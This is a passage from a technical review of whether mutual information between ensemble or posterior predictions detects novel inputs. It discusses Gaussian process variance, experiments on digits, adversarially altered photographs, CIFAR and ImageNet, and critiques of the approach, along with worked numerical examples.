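$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

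where the length scale $\ell$ determines how quickly the values at two inputs become unrelated as the inputs move apart. Before any data arrive, the variance of the function's value is $k(x,x) = 1$ at every input.

Now add a single training example at $x_1$, whose output includes noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The variance at another input $x$ becomes

$$v(x) = 1 - \frac{k(x, x_1)^2}{1 + \sigma^2}.$$

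If the noise is negligible, the variance is 0 at the training input, 0.22 at a distance of half a length scale, 0.63 at one length scale and 0.98 at two. One example therefore makes the plausible functions agree near it but has almost no effect far away.

With $n$ training inputs, the formula is

$$v(x) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x)\, k(x, x_i), \qquad \beta(x) = (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\, k_x,$$

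where $K$ contains the kernel values between pairs of training inputs, $k_x$ contains those between $x$ and each training input, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The training outputs don't appear anywhere in the formula. With the kernel and noise level fixed, the variance depends only on where the training inputs are, which is what one would want from a test of novelty.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, compare the sum with a kernel density estimate, which estimates how common inputs are in each region by placing a small bump on each training input and adding up the bumps. On this reading, the uncertainty is roughly a constant minus the density of the training inputs, which would make it a very good novelty score. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best possible novelty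 score is the density of novel inputs divided by the density of familiar ones, and that if novel inputs are spread evenly, this ratio ranks inputs in the same order as a constant minus the familiar density.

The formula for the variance is exact, but it is only analogous to a density estimate. With the noise variance of 0.02 that D'Angelo and Henning used in their two-dimensional examples, one training example reduces the variance at its own location from 1 to 0.020, and ten examples at the same location reduce it to 0.002. The amount subtracted rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, whereas a density estimate would count the ten examples as ten times as much evidence. Some of the weights $\beta_i$ can also be negative, unlike those of a density estimate, although D'Angelo and Henning state otherwise. For example, if two training inputs lie close together on the same side of $x$, the further one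 can get a negative weight. The total subtracted is never negative, so a training example never increases the variance.

The result carries over directly from variance to MI. With Gaussian noise, the MI between a new output and the unknown function is

$$I = \tfrac12 \log\left(1 + \frac{v(x)}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which always increases with $v$. With the same noise variance of 0.02, the MI is 0.49 bits at the location of a single training example and 2.84 bits far from all the data. MI and variance rank inputs identically here, so they have the same AUC.

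D'Angelo and Henning illustrate the effect with 50 training inputs from two concentric rings. The empty centre and the gap between the rings should count as novel, even though data surround them. The squared-exponential kernel gave high uncertainty in both places, but the kernels corresponding to some common network designs did not.

Novelty is harder to detect in images, because the distance between two images' pixel values is a poor guide to their similarity. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to distinguish two handwritten digits, using 1,000 training images for each pair. With the other eight digits as novel inputs, the squared-exponential kernel's mean AUC was between 0.85 and 0.89, depending on the length scale. With pictures of clothing, it was between 0.89 and 0.99. These results are respectable, but a kernel without the density interpretation did about as well, at 0.88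 and 0.995. Some novel images were closer in pixel distance to the training images than some familiar test images were, so no length scale could give low uncertainty to all the familiar images and high uncertainty to all the novel ones.

### Why use mutual information rather than entropy

The Gaussian process example supports using disagreement as a sign of novelty, but it gives no reason to prefer MI to predictive entropy. Its noise has the same variance everywhere, so entropy also increases with $v$ and ranks inputs in the same order. The two scores can rank inputs differently when some familiar inputs are more ambiguous than others.

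The four models in the first section's table illustrate how ambiguous familiar images can make entropy a worse test of novelty than MI. Suppose one familiar image in five is ambiguous, and all four models give label A a probability of 0.5 on those images and 0.99 on the other familiar ones. On every novel image, three models give label A a probability of 0.99 and one gives it 0.01. The novel images then have an entropy of 0.82 bits, which is above the 0.08 bits of the clear familiar images but below the 1 bit of the ambiguous ones, so the AUC of entropy is 0.8. The MI is 0.74 bits on every novel image and zero on every familiar one, so its AUC is 1.

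The advantage depends on how many familiar images are ambiguous. If none were, both scores would have an AUC of 1 in this example.

### Images between two digits

Smith and Gal tested this reasoning in 2018 with a dropout network trained on handwritten digits. To make ambiguous images that still looked like digits, they used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. These numbers are the image's position in "latent space". Moving gradually from one digit's position to another's, and reconstructing an image at each step, produces shapes that someone might have written.

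Mixing the same two images pixel by pixel produces one faded digit on top of another, unlike anything in the training data. Both methods produce some images whose label is unclear, but only the pixel mixtures are unfamiliar.

Entropy rose along both routes wherever the label became unclear. MI stayed roughly constant along the latent route and had a clear peak along the pixel route. Smith and Gal repeated the comparison for 3,000 random pairs of images from different classes, using the halfway point between the two images in each pair. Again, MI distinguished the two kinds of mixture and entropy did not.

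This is the cleanest evidence for preferring MI to entropy, because both kinds of image are ambiguous and differ mainly in familiarity. However, it assumes that the autoencoder's in-between images resemble the training data. Smith and Gal also found that the dropout network was confident about some images that looked like nonsense.

### Manipulated cats and dogs

Smith and Gal's second experiment used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of objects, and retrained its final part with dropout. They computed the scores from 20 dropout runs per photograph, and tried to detect photographs that an attack had altered slightly to change the network's answer.

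The table gives the AUC for three standard attacks at two strengths. Smith and Gal do not report the last column, which gives the AUC when low entropy is treated as the warning sign (1 minus the AUC of entropy).

| Attack | Strength | MI | Entropy | Entropy, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 5 | 0.728 | 0.071 | 0.929 |
| Basic iterative | 10 | 0.708 | 0.069 | 0.931 |
| Momentum iterative | 5 | 0.657 | 0.048 | 0.952 |
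| Momentum iterative | 10 | 0.661 | 0.053 | 0.947 |
| Fast gradient | 5 | 0.557 | 0.426 | 0.574 |
| Fast gradient | 10 | 0.529 | 0.480 | 0.520 |

Smith and Gal concluded that only MI gave a useful AUC. Even MI was close to chance on the fast gradient attack. When they kept only the altered photographs that had changed the network's answer, MI's AUC on that attack fell to 0.50 at strength 5 and 0.49 at strength 10.

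Entropy nevertheless separated the two groups far better than MI did on both iterative attacks, but in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. The network was more confident about the altered photographs than about ordinary ones. Smith and Gal explain that an attack pushes probability towards a wrong label, which lowers the entropy as a side effect.

MI had a higher AUC than entropy on the altered photographs, even though MI can never exceed entropy, because the AUC depends only on how each score ranks the photographs. For example, an altered photograph might have 0.10 bits of entropy, of which 0.05 is MI, while an unclear photograph of a dog has 0.90 bits of entropy, of which 0.02 is MI. MI would then rank the altered photograph above the photograph of the dog, although its entropy is lower.

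The reversed entropy score would win on these attacks if somebody had chosen the direction in advance. But it makes little sense as a test of novelty, because it would flag the clearest photographs of cats and dogs and pass anything that left the network unsure. It also fails on ordinary novel images. Turkoglu and colleagues found an AUC of 0.819 for the entropy of an ensemble on novel photographs, so reversing the sign there would give 0.181. The attack experiment therefore shows that MI moved in the expected direction when entropy did not, but it doesn't show that MI was the stronger signal.

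The choice of familiar images also makes the result harder to interpret. Smith and Gal counted test photographs with added random noise as familiar. A test of novelty in the usual sense might be expected to flag these photographs, but here each flag counted as a false alarm. The noise may also have raised the entropy of the familiar group, which would help explain the very low AUCs in the entropy column.

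Attackers who know about this kind of detector can defeat it, and Smith and Gal don't present dropout as a convincing defence. Most later tests of MI use novel images that were not designed to fool the model.

### Three ways to measure disagreement

MI is only one way to put a number on how far the models differ. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, derive a family of measures from loss functions, which assign a penalty to each prediction once the true label is known. Write $L(q, p)$ for the average penalty for predicting probabilities $q$ when the labels actually follow $p$. Let $p_w$ be the prediction of one parameter setting and $\bar p$ the average prediction. The epistemic uncertainty is then

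$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[L(\bar p, p_w) - L(p_w, p_w)\big],$$

the average penalty that the model could avoid by learning which setting is right.

Each loss gives a different measure. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, and it yields MI. The Brier loss is the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities, and it yields the average squared distance between each model's prediction and $\bar p$, which is closely related to the variance of the predictions. The zero-one loss is 1 if the most probable label is wrong and 0 otherwise. It yields the average difference between the probability each model gives its own top label and the probability it gives the top label of $\bar p$.

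The next table applies the three measures to two sets of four models with two labels. The MI is in bits.

| Probability of label A, model by model | Log (MI) | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.245 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the second row, all four models predict label A but assign it different probabilities. Of the three measures, only the zero-one measure is unaffected by this difference.

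Hofman and colleagues compared the three measures on the same trained models. For CIFAR-10, they used an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout, and a Laplace approximation to the posterior of the last layer. For ImageNet and Food101 (photographs of 101 dishes), they added dropout or a Laplace approximation to an existing network. They scored up to 10,000 familiar and 10,000 novel images in each of three runs. The table gives some of the mean AUCs.

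| Familiar | Novel | Method | Log (MI) | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | Ensemble | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Ensemble | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | Dropout | 0.711 | 0.688 | 0.550 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | Laplace | 0.789 | 0.713 | 0.678 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | Dropout | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.857 |
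| ImageNet | SVHN | Laplace | 0.994 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| Food101 | SVHN | Dropout | 0.971 | 0.785 | 0.934 |
| Food101 | SVHN | Laplace | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

Places365 contains photographs of scenes. ImageNet-O contains images of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its makers selected these images because an existing classifier confidently assigned them to ImageNet classes.

MI had the highest mean AUC in all 23 combinations of datasets and method that Hofman and colleagues report, including those left out of the table. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it led the zero-one measure by 0.04 to 0.13, but the Brier measure by only 0.004 to 0.013. The lead over the Brier measure is small compared with the differences between laboratories. For example, the teacher ensemble of Park and colleagues had an AUC of 0.94 on SVHN, compared with 0.87 for Hofman and colleagues.

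With ImageNet as the familiar data, the Brier measure sometimes did much worse, and with dropout on SVHN it scored only 0.580. A likely reason is that squared distances become tiny when predictions are spread over many labels. Suppose one model spreads its probability evenly over 100 labels and a second spreads it over 100 different ones. They disagree completely, so the MI is 1 bit, but the Brier measure is only 0.005. Now suppose one model gives a label a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, and both put the rest on the same second label. The MI is only 0.09 bits, but the Brier measure is 0.045, nine times as high as in the first case, so it would rank this milder disagreement above the complete one.

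In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, a later version of the study, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) suggest that MI also succeeds because the log loss heavily penalises overconfident predictions. They warn against treating the result as universal, because the AUC depends on the kind of novelty in the test as well as the quality of the measure.

The small run-to-run spreads on ImageNet and Food101 don't show how much the AUC would change with retraining, because those runs drew new samples of images but reused the same trained network.

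### A direct comparison with entropy

Hofman and colleagues compared MI with other measures of disagreement, not with predictive entropy. Turkoglu and colleagues recently compared MI with entropy, using CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data. They tested an ordinary ensemble and their own singular value ensemble, which needs fewer resources. Its members share one pretrained network and differ mainly in how strongly they weight fixed directions in that network's weight matrices.

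| Method | MI | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.825 | 0.819 |
| Singular value ensemble | 0.827 | 0.839 |

MI was slightly better for the ordinary ensemble and slightly worse for the singular value ensemble. These figures come from a single run, so neither difference means much. Turkoglu and colleagues nevertheless call MI the more informative score for detecting novel data, but the results for their own method don't support that claim.

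Near-equal scores are to be expected if few of the familiar images are truly ambiguous. The result is compatible with Smith and Gal's experiment on digits, where the ambiguity was deliberate. But it suggests that MI's theoretical advantage over entropy can make very little difference on the photographs that researchers commonly use.

### How good the figures are

An AUC of 0.711, the result for dropout on ImageNet-O, means that a random familiar image scores higher than a random novel one 29% of the time. The Laplace approximation reduces this to 21%. Both are clearly better than guessing, but neither would make a reliable detector. On CIFAR-10, MI had AUCs between 0.829 and 0.872, which means it put roughly one in six to eight such pairs in the wrong order. MI came close to perfect separation only when the novel images were very different from the familiar ones, such as house numbers shown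 to a network trained on food.

A detector with an AUC above 0.8 can still miss many novel inputs. In the comparison by Turkoglu and colleagues, the ordinary ensemble had an AUC of 0.825 using MI. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 57% of the novel ones.

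## The case that uncertainty about labels is not a test of novelty

The case for MI depends on the assumption that plausible models which agree on familiar inputs will disagree on novel ones. D'Angelo and Henning object that Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this, because the posterior depends only on how well each parameter setting fits the labels and on its prior probability. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits an input, and that measuring it better will not show whether the input belongs to the training distribution. Neither group denies that such scores sometimes get a high AUC.

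### Two hypotheses that differ everywhere

D'Angelo and Henning begin with a model that contains only two hypotheses, $g$ and $h$, which make different predictions for every input. The labels follow $g$, and the training inputs all come from a limited region. With enough data from that region, the posterior puts all its weight on $g$, and disagreement disappears everywhere, including far from the data.

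For example, suppose $g$ gives the correct label of each cat or dog photograph a probability of 0.9, and $h$ gives it 0.6. On trucks, $g$ gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, and $h$ gives "dog" 0.99. When $g$ and $h$ have equal weight, the MI of a truck is 0.92 bits. After ten correctly labelled photographs, $g$ has 58 times the weight of $h$, and the MI of a truck is 0.10 bits. After twenty, the MI is 0.002 bits and the model gives "cat" a probability of about 0.99 on trucks, although none of the photographs showed a truck.

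The AUC is still 1, because the MI of the cat and dog photographs has also fallen, from 0.09 to 0.0001 bits, and trucks still score about fourteen times as high. But trucks score higher only because $g$ and $h$ were chosen to differ more on trucks than on cats and dogs. With the same training data, $g$ and $h$ could have differed by the same amount everywhere, in which case every input would have the same MI and the AUC would be 0.5. They could also have nearly agreed on trucks, in which case trucks would have the lowest scores.

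The thought experiment refutes a general claim about Bayesian models, but it does not show what happens in neural networks, which can represent far more than two functions. D'Angelo and Henning therefore studied networks whose posterior they could compute exactly.

### The prior that a network implies

How much the plausible models disagree about trucks depends on which functions fit the cats and dogs, and on how much prior probability those functions had. People building a Bayesian neural network set this prior over functions indirectly, by choosing an architecture and a distribution over weights.

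For very wide networks, the implied prior has a known form. Each output is a sum of many independent random contributions, and such sums approach a bell curve. With suitably scaled random weights, an infinitely wide network is therefore a Gaussian process, and its architecture determines the kernel. The formula for the posterior variance still holds, except that the prior variance $k(x,x)$ may now differ between inputs. With one training input $x_1$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, it is

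$$v(x) = k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1) + \sigma^2}.$$

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. With one hidden layer, unit variances for weights and biases, and inputs with $d$ coordinates, the kernel is

$$k(x,x') = 1 + \frac{\sqrt{a\,a'}}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big), \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{1 + x \cdot x'/d}{\sqrt{a\,a'}},$$

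where $a = 1 + \lVert x\rVert^2/d$ and $a'$ is the same quantity for $x'$. Setting $x' = x$ gives a prior variance of $1.5 + \lVert x\rVert^2/2d$, which grows with the length of the input. The covariance depends on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, whereas the squared-exponential kernel depends only on distance.

With a single training input at $(2,2)$ and a noise variance of 0.02, the squared-exponential kernel gives the points $(0,0)$, $(4,4)$ and $(4,0)$ the same posterior variance, because all three are 2.83 away from the training input. The ReLU kernel gives them variances of 0.73, 0.89 and 1.75, so its variance doesn't measure distance from the data.

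D'Angelo and Henning mapped the uncertainty of models given 20 training inputs from two clusters. With the squared-exponential kernel, uncertainty was low around the clusters and high elsewhere, but with the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network, it did not follow the clusters. Other common designs also solved the prediction task well, and their uncertainty away from the data varied widely.

They repeated the experiment with finite networks to check whether the infinite width caused the problem. They sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but slow, and got maps that resembled those of the infinite networks. They also tried a classification task, which is closer to the usual setting for MI. The plausible ReLU networks again agreed in some regions that contained no training data. These results make it hard to attribute the problem to a poor approximation of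 the posterior.

Some network designs can avoid the problem, at least in two dimensions. D'Angelo and Henning found that units that compute a cosine, which imply a kernel close to the squared-exponential one, gave uncertainty much better suited to detection. The prior distribution over weights also matters. In a one-dimensional example, they changed only whether the variance of the weights shrank as the network got wider. Both versions fitted the data, but their uncertainty elsewhere was very different, so a researcher cannot tell from accuracy on familiar inputs which prior will detect novelty.

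The missing link to distance seems to matter less on images, since the one-layer ReLU kernel detected clothing among digits with an AUC of 0.995 in the previous section. However, D'Angelo and Henning also examined two-dimensional slices through the space of possible images, and the images with the lowest uncertainty under the ReLU network barely looked like digits. One familiar digit had a much higher uncertainty than one of the pictures of clothing.

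An AUC covers only the novel images somebody chose to test. D'Angelo and Henning therefore suggest generating inputs that have low uncertainty and checking whether they resemble the training data.

### When better predictions weaken the signal

Even a researcher who could choose any prior might not want one that detects novelty. D'Angelo and Henning drew 35 noisy training points from about two periods of a sine curve, with inputs between 0 and 12.5. They compared the squared-exponential kernel with a periodic kernel, under which every plausible function repeats.

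The periodic kernel predicted better, with a mean squared error on test data of 0.014 compared with 0.029 for the squared-exponential kernel, although the spreads of 0.008 and 0.016 are large. The training data were also more probable under the periodic prior. Researchers often choose the prior that makes the training data most probable, which here would be the one that is worse at detecting novelty.

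It is easy to see why the novelty signal disappears. If every plausible function repeats with period $p$, then $f(x+p) = f(x)$ for all of them, and so

$$v(x+p) = v(x).$$

An input of 100 has the same uncertainty as its counterpart inside the training range. If the novel inputs are spread over the period in the same way as the familiar ones, the AUC is 0.5.

The confidence at 100 is justified because the true curve is periodic. Low uncertainty is therefore a correct sign that the prediction can be trusted, but it gives no indication that the input is new. D'Angelo and Henning built this example to make their point, and few real problems have such a convenient structure. But all generalisation requires some assumption about how the training data relate to other inputs, and the stronger that assumption is, the less room it leaves for disagreement.

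*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes the opposite situation, in which Bayesian networks stay uncertain and predict badly as a result. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, which the network receives as zero, so a weight that multiplies such a pixel has no effect on any training prediction. If the prior treats this weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior, however many digits the network learns from. Each sampled model then multiplies a bright corner pixel in a corrupted image by a different random weight.

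This is what a novelty detector needs, but it can make the predictions much less accurate. In a CIFAR-10 experiment that Izmailov and colleagues report, a Bayesian network labelled 44% of heavily pixelated images correctly, while a single conventionally trained network managed 69%. On ordinary test images, the Bayesian network was more accurate by over five percentage points. Conventional training pushes unused weights towards zero, so the bright corner has almost no effect on the single network's output.

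As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives little variance to weights in directions along which the training inputs don't vary. This prior improved accuracy on shifted data. They were not trying to detect novelty, but the prior should also make the sampled models agree more about corrupted images, which would lower the MI.

Li and colleagues found a similar conflict when they trained for detection directly. Outlier exposure trains a network to give every label the same probability on an extra set of novel images. A network trained this way on CIFAR-10 was better at detecting most new kinds of images. But its accuracy was more than 10% lower than with ordinary training when images of familiar kinds of objects came from other sources or were corrupted.

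Outlier exposure can also stop MI from detecting novel inputs. In a research note, Andreas (2021) considers an ensemble whose members all learn to give uniform predictions on novel inputs. Each member then represents uncertainty better and the entropy is at its maximum, but the MI is zero because the members all agree.

*The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) proposes a way to resolve the conflict. Its model predicts a distribution over label probabilities for each input. Training widens that distribution on novel examples while leaving the uncertainty of the final prediction unchanged, so the model can flag an image as novel and still label it confidently. This training requires a supply of novel examples. Because the model learns the distribution's width from those examples, the Bayesian argument for trusting it on other kinds of novelty no longer applies.

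### Which label fits, and whether any does

In their central example, Li and colleagues trained a standard image network on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs. The network's internal features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the AUC for detecting dogs was 0.537, barely better than chance.

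That AUC is for the Mahalanobis distance, not MI. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how the features vary within classes. How far the result carries over to MI depends on where the plausible models come from. If they share one network and differ only in the last layer, their MI depends only on the shared features, so two images with identical features must have the same MI. Separately trained networks can learn different features, and some might separate dogs from cats by accident.

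To test shared features more thoroughly, Li and colleagues measured how well a detector could do with them under favorable conditions. They trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and novel images, although a real detector would never have the novel ones to train on. The familiar images came from ImageNet, and the novel ones came from ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside ImageNet's classes. Even with the largest network they tried, the AUC stayed below 0.95. They call the shortfall from 1 irreducible, which is a little strong because a non-linear classifier might do better. Still, the result suggests that any score computed from those features would rate some novel images as familiar.

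Another experiment used familiar images that deserve more than one label. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and human annotators had recorded which labels apply to each photograph. Networks were much less certain about the multi-label photographs than about other familiar ones. With these photographs as the familiar group and ImageNet-OOD as the novel group, the AUC was only about 0.6.

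This result is a serious problem for scores such as the entropy or largest label probability of a single network, the kind Li and colleagues used here. It is much weaker evidence against MI, which discounts this sort of ambiguity, as it did in Smith and Gal's experiment with digits.

MI helps less with the opposite error, confidence on novel images. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar photographs, so every score based on label uncertainty performed at about chance. MI cannot exceed the predictive entropy, so it will also be low if the averaged prediction is confident. One confident network doesn't guarantee a confident average, because another network might be equally sure of a different label. But if the plausible models all learned to associate stripes with zebras, their predictions would not distinguish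 the texture from the animal.

The argument therefore also applies to MI, although most of the experiments don't test it. Every plausible model may recognise cats by their fur and ears. The models would then agree that a dog is a cat, so the MI would be low. Agreement about the night-time cat in the first section was harmless because "cat" was correct, but this classifier has no correct label for a dog.

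Li and colleagues tried adding a label for "none of these", so that a model could classify inputs as novel directly. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It could reject bottles and cans, but it had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. The extra label works when novel inputs resemble the examples used to train it, but often nobody knows in advance what the novel inputs will be.

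A novel input also may not always deserve a warning. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Thresholds on its uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted about 95% of pairs from a collection based on image captions. They count this as a failure of detection, but the caption pairs pose the same task with the same three labels, so the model's confidence is a failure only if its answers are wrong or somebody needs to know that the source has changed.

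### What happens as the data grow

Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty and novelty are different things. As the amount of familiar data grows without limit, the posterior contracts until the model is certain of its parameters, and the MI is then zero for every input. If low epistemic uncertainty meant that an input was familiar, they reason, no input would then be novel.

They illustrate this with a Bayesian last layer on a network pretrained on ImageNet. The layer distinguishes airplanes, dogs and trucks, and its posterior comes from a Laplace approximation. As they added training data, the posterior contracted and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single setting of the parameters.

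The score they plot, however, is the largest label probability in the averaged prediction. As the posterior contracts, this score approaches the largest label probability of the single best model, which still varies between inputs and can still rank them, while MI approaches zero. The experiment therefore shows that averaging over parameters helps less as data accumulate, but not what happens to a ranking by MI.

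The approximation may also have contributed to the decline. A Laplace approximation narrows as data is added because of its Hessian matrix, which describes the curvature of the training loss. Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov (2023), in *Unveiling Empirical Pathologies of Laplace Approximation for Uncertainty Estimation*, found that fitting this matrix in the conventional way made novelty detection worse, and that tuning only the width of the prior could work better.

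### A model with two weights

A simple model shows how contraction affects MI itself. Suppose the output is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The previous section's formula for Gaussian noise then gives an MI of $\tfrac12 \log(1 + v(x))$, where $v(x)$ is the posterior variance of $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$.

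First let all $n$ training inputs be $(1,0)$. They provide information only about $w_1$, so $v$ is $1/(1+n)$ at $(1,0)$ and stays at 1 at $(0,1)$. As $n$ grows without limit, the MI falls to zero on the familiar input and doesn't change on the novel one. This is the same effect as with the black corner pixels. It contradicts the premise that enough familiar data always makes a model certain of its parameters, and D'Angelo and Henning themselves note that disagreement outside the region of the data need not vanish.

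Real data are rarely so tidy. Suppose instead that half of the inputs are $(1, \varepsilon)$ and half are $(1, -\varepsilon)$, so that they vary slightly along the second axis. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, and the variance at any input is

$$v(x) = \frac{x_1^2}{1+n} + \frac{x_2^2}{1+n\varepsilon^2}.$$

At $(0,1)$ this is $1/(1+n\varepsilon^2)$, which now shrinks to zero. Here is the MI in bits for $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

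| Training inputs | MI at $(1, 0.1)$, familiar | MI at $(0, 1)$, novel | Novel divided by familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.47 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.063 | 46 |
| 100,000 | 0.000014 | 0.00072 | 50 |

The posterior contracts just as Li and colleagues describe, and the novel input loses nearly all of its MI. But the MI of the familiar inputs falls even faster. The variance at $(0,1)$ becomes $1/\varepsilon^2$, or 100, times the variance at $(1,0)$, the centre of the training data. It is only 50 times the variance at the training inputs themselves, because they also lie slightly off the first axis. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is 1 in every row. It drops to 0.5 only in the limit, where all the scores are zero and therefore tie.

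Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, give a formula that extends this beyond linear models. For a large number $N$ of training items, the variance of the model's output $f(x)$ is approximately

$$v(x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f(x)^\top F^{-1}\, \nabla f(x).$$

Here $\nabla f(x)$ describes how the output responds to small changes in each parameter. The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how much information an average training item provides about the parameters, so it doesn't grow with $N$. More data of the same kind therefore divides every variance by the same factor, without changing their order. Like Jain and Bates's result for large training sets, the derivation requires strong conditions that neural networks generally violate.

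Contraction thus shrinks the signal without necessarily spoiling the ranking, but the ranking can be bad to begin with. In the two-weight model, the input $(-1,0)$ is on the opposite side of the origin from all the training data, yet its variance is $1/(1+n)$, lower than that of the training inputs. At $(0,0)$ the variance is zero, because every setting of the weights gives an output of zero. A test that used either point as its novel input would have an AUC of 0, with any amount of data. The score is high only for inputs that depend on weights that the training data barely constrain, and an input can be new in many other ways.

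### How far a defence can go

A defender of MI can accept the two-hypothesis argument and reply that nobody uses such a model. In practice, the defender can say, MI only needs the priors of real networks to produce disagreement on the novel inputs that people care about, and the AUCs in the previous section suggest that they often do. This is a reasonable defence of the practice, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that the method works because it is Bayesian, and must accept that every success depends on a particular architecture, prior and set of novel inputs.

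Another reply is to choose a better prior. *FSP-Laplace* (2024) places the prior on functions instead of weights and then uses a Laplace approximation. Its tests include novelty detection on images, but they use predictive entropy rather than MI. D'Angelo and Henning anticipated this approach. Such methods, including FSP-Laplace, enforce the prior at a chosen set of inputs, which FSP-Laplace calls "context points". If these points don't cover the region where novel inputs appear, the network's own implied prior applies there. Choosing the points well requires some idea of what the novel inputs will look like, which is close to training on novel examples.

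Defenders can respond to the objection about contraction by pointing to the preserved ranking, or by recommending the method for small datasets, where contraction has not gone far. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that Bayesian scores outperformed the corresponding single-network scores on digits and CIFAR-10 with at most 5,000 training items. The scores they introduced average the networks' raw outputs, so the result supports Bayesian averaging more directly than it supports MI.

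The preserved ranking also assumes that the sampled models differ only because the data are limited. As the variation from limited data shrinks, differences due to random seeds or a crude approximation can outweigh it. Measurement is needed to establish whether the disagreement shrinks in large networks.

None of these replies addresses the classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. A defender can say that MI was only meant to measure uncertainty about the prediction, which is a good answer for the periodic curve, where the confident prediction was right. But the classifier's confident prediction for a dog is wrong, and training on more photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks would not make the plausible models' predictions for the dog differ.

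## The case for other scores

Some researchers accept that a model's uncertainty can reveal novel inputs but doubt that MI is the best way to measure it. They object that MI summarises disagreement badly, that a single number doesn't show which labels the models disagree about, or that a network's internal features indicate novelty better than its label probabilities do.

### Conflict or ignorance

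In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and check MI against them. With two labels, the plausible models' predictions for an input form a distribution over one number, the probability of label A. Wimmer and colleagues argue that when nothing is known about the input, this distribution should be uniform from 0 to 1 and epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum. But the MI of the uniform distribution is only 0.28 bits. MI reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half of the plausible models give label A a probability of 1 and the other half give it 0, even though that distribution excludes every probability in between. The paper concludes that MI measures conflict among the plausible models' predictions rather than ignorance.

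They also want epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when the distribution shifts without changing width. For uniform distributions from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.45 to 0.85, they report MIs of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. The exact integrals give 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so the MI does change, but by much less than they report.

They also wrongly claim that MI can fall when the predictions spread further apart around the same average. If the average is fixed, so is the predictive entropy. Entropy is concave, so spreading the predictions can only lower their average entropy, which raises the MI. In their example, the average moves from 0.7 to 0.5, and the MI still rises, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits.

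This also weakens their complaint about the even spread. Suppose we replace each probability $\theta$ in the even spread by 1 with probability $\theta$ and by 0 otherwise. The average stays at 0.5, the predictions move further apart, and the result is the half-and-half split. Any measure that always rises when predictions spread around a fixed average must therefore rank the split above the even spread, so it can't be highest for the even spread.

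Their experiments matter more for detecting novelty than the list of properties. They trained a network on images of rectangles, then showed it irregular polygons. With a Laplace approximation, nearly all the extra uncertainty appeared in the MI. With an ensemble of ten networks, both the MI and the average entropy rose, so a detector that used only MI would have discarded part of the ensemble's response to the new shapes.

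### Several quantities called "epistemic"

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that such disputes persist because "epistemic uncertainty" has several meanings. Researchers use it for the entropy of the parameters, for the amount by which unlimited data would reduce the predictive entropy, and for MI.

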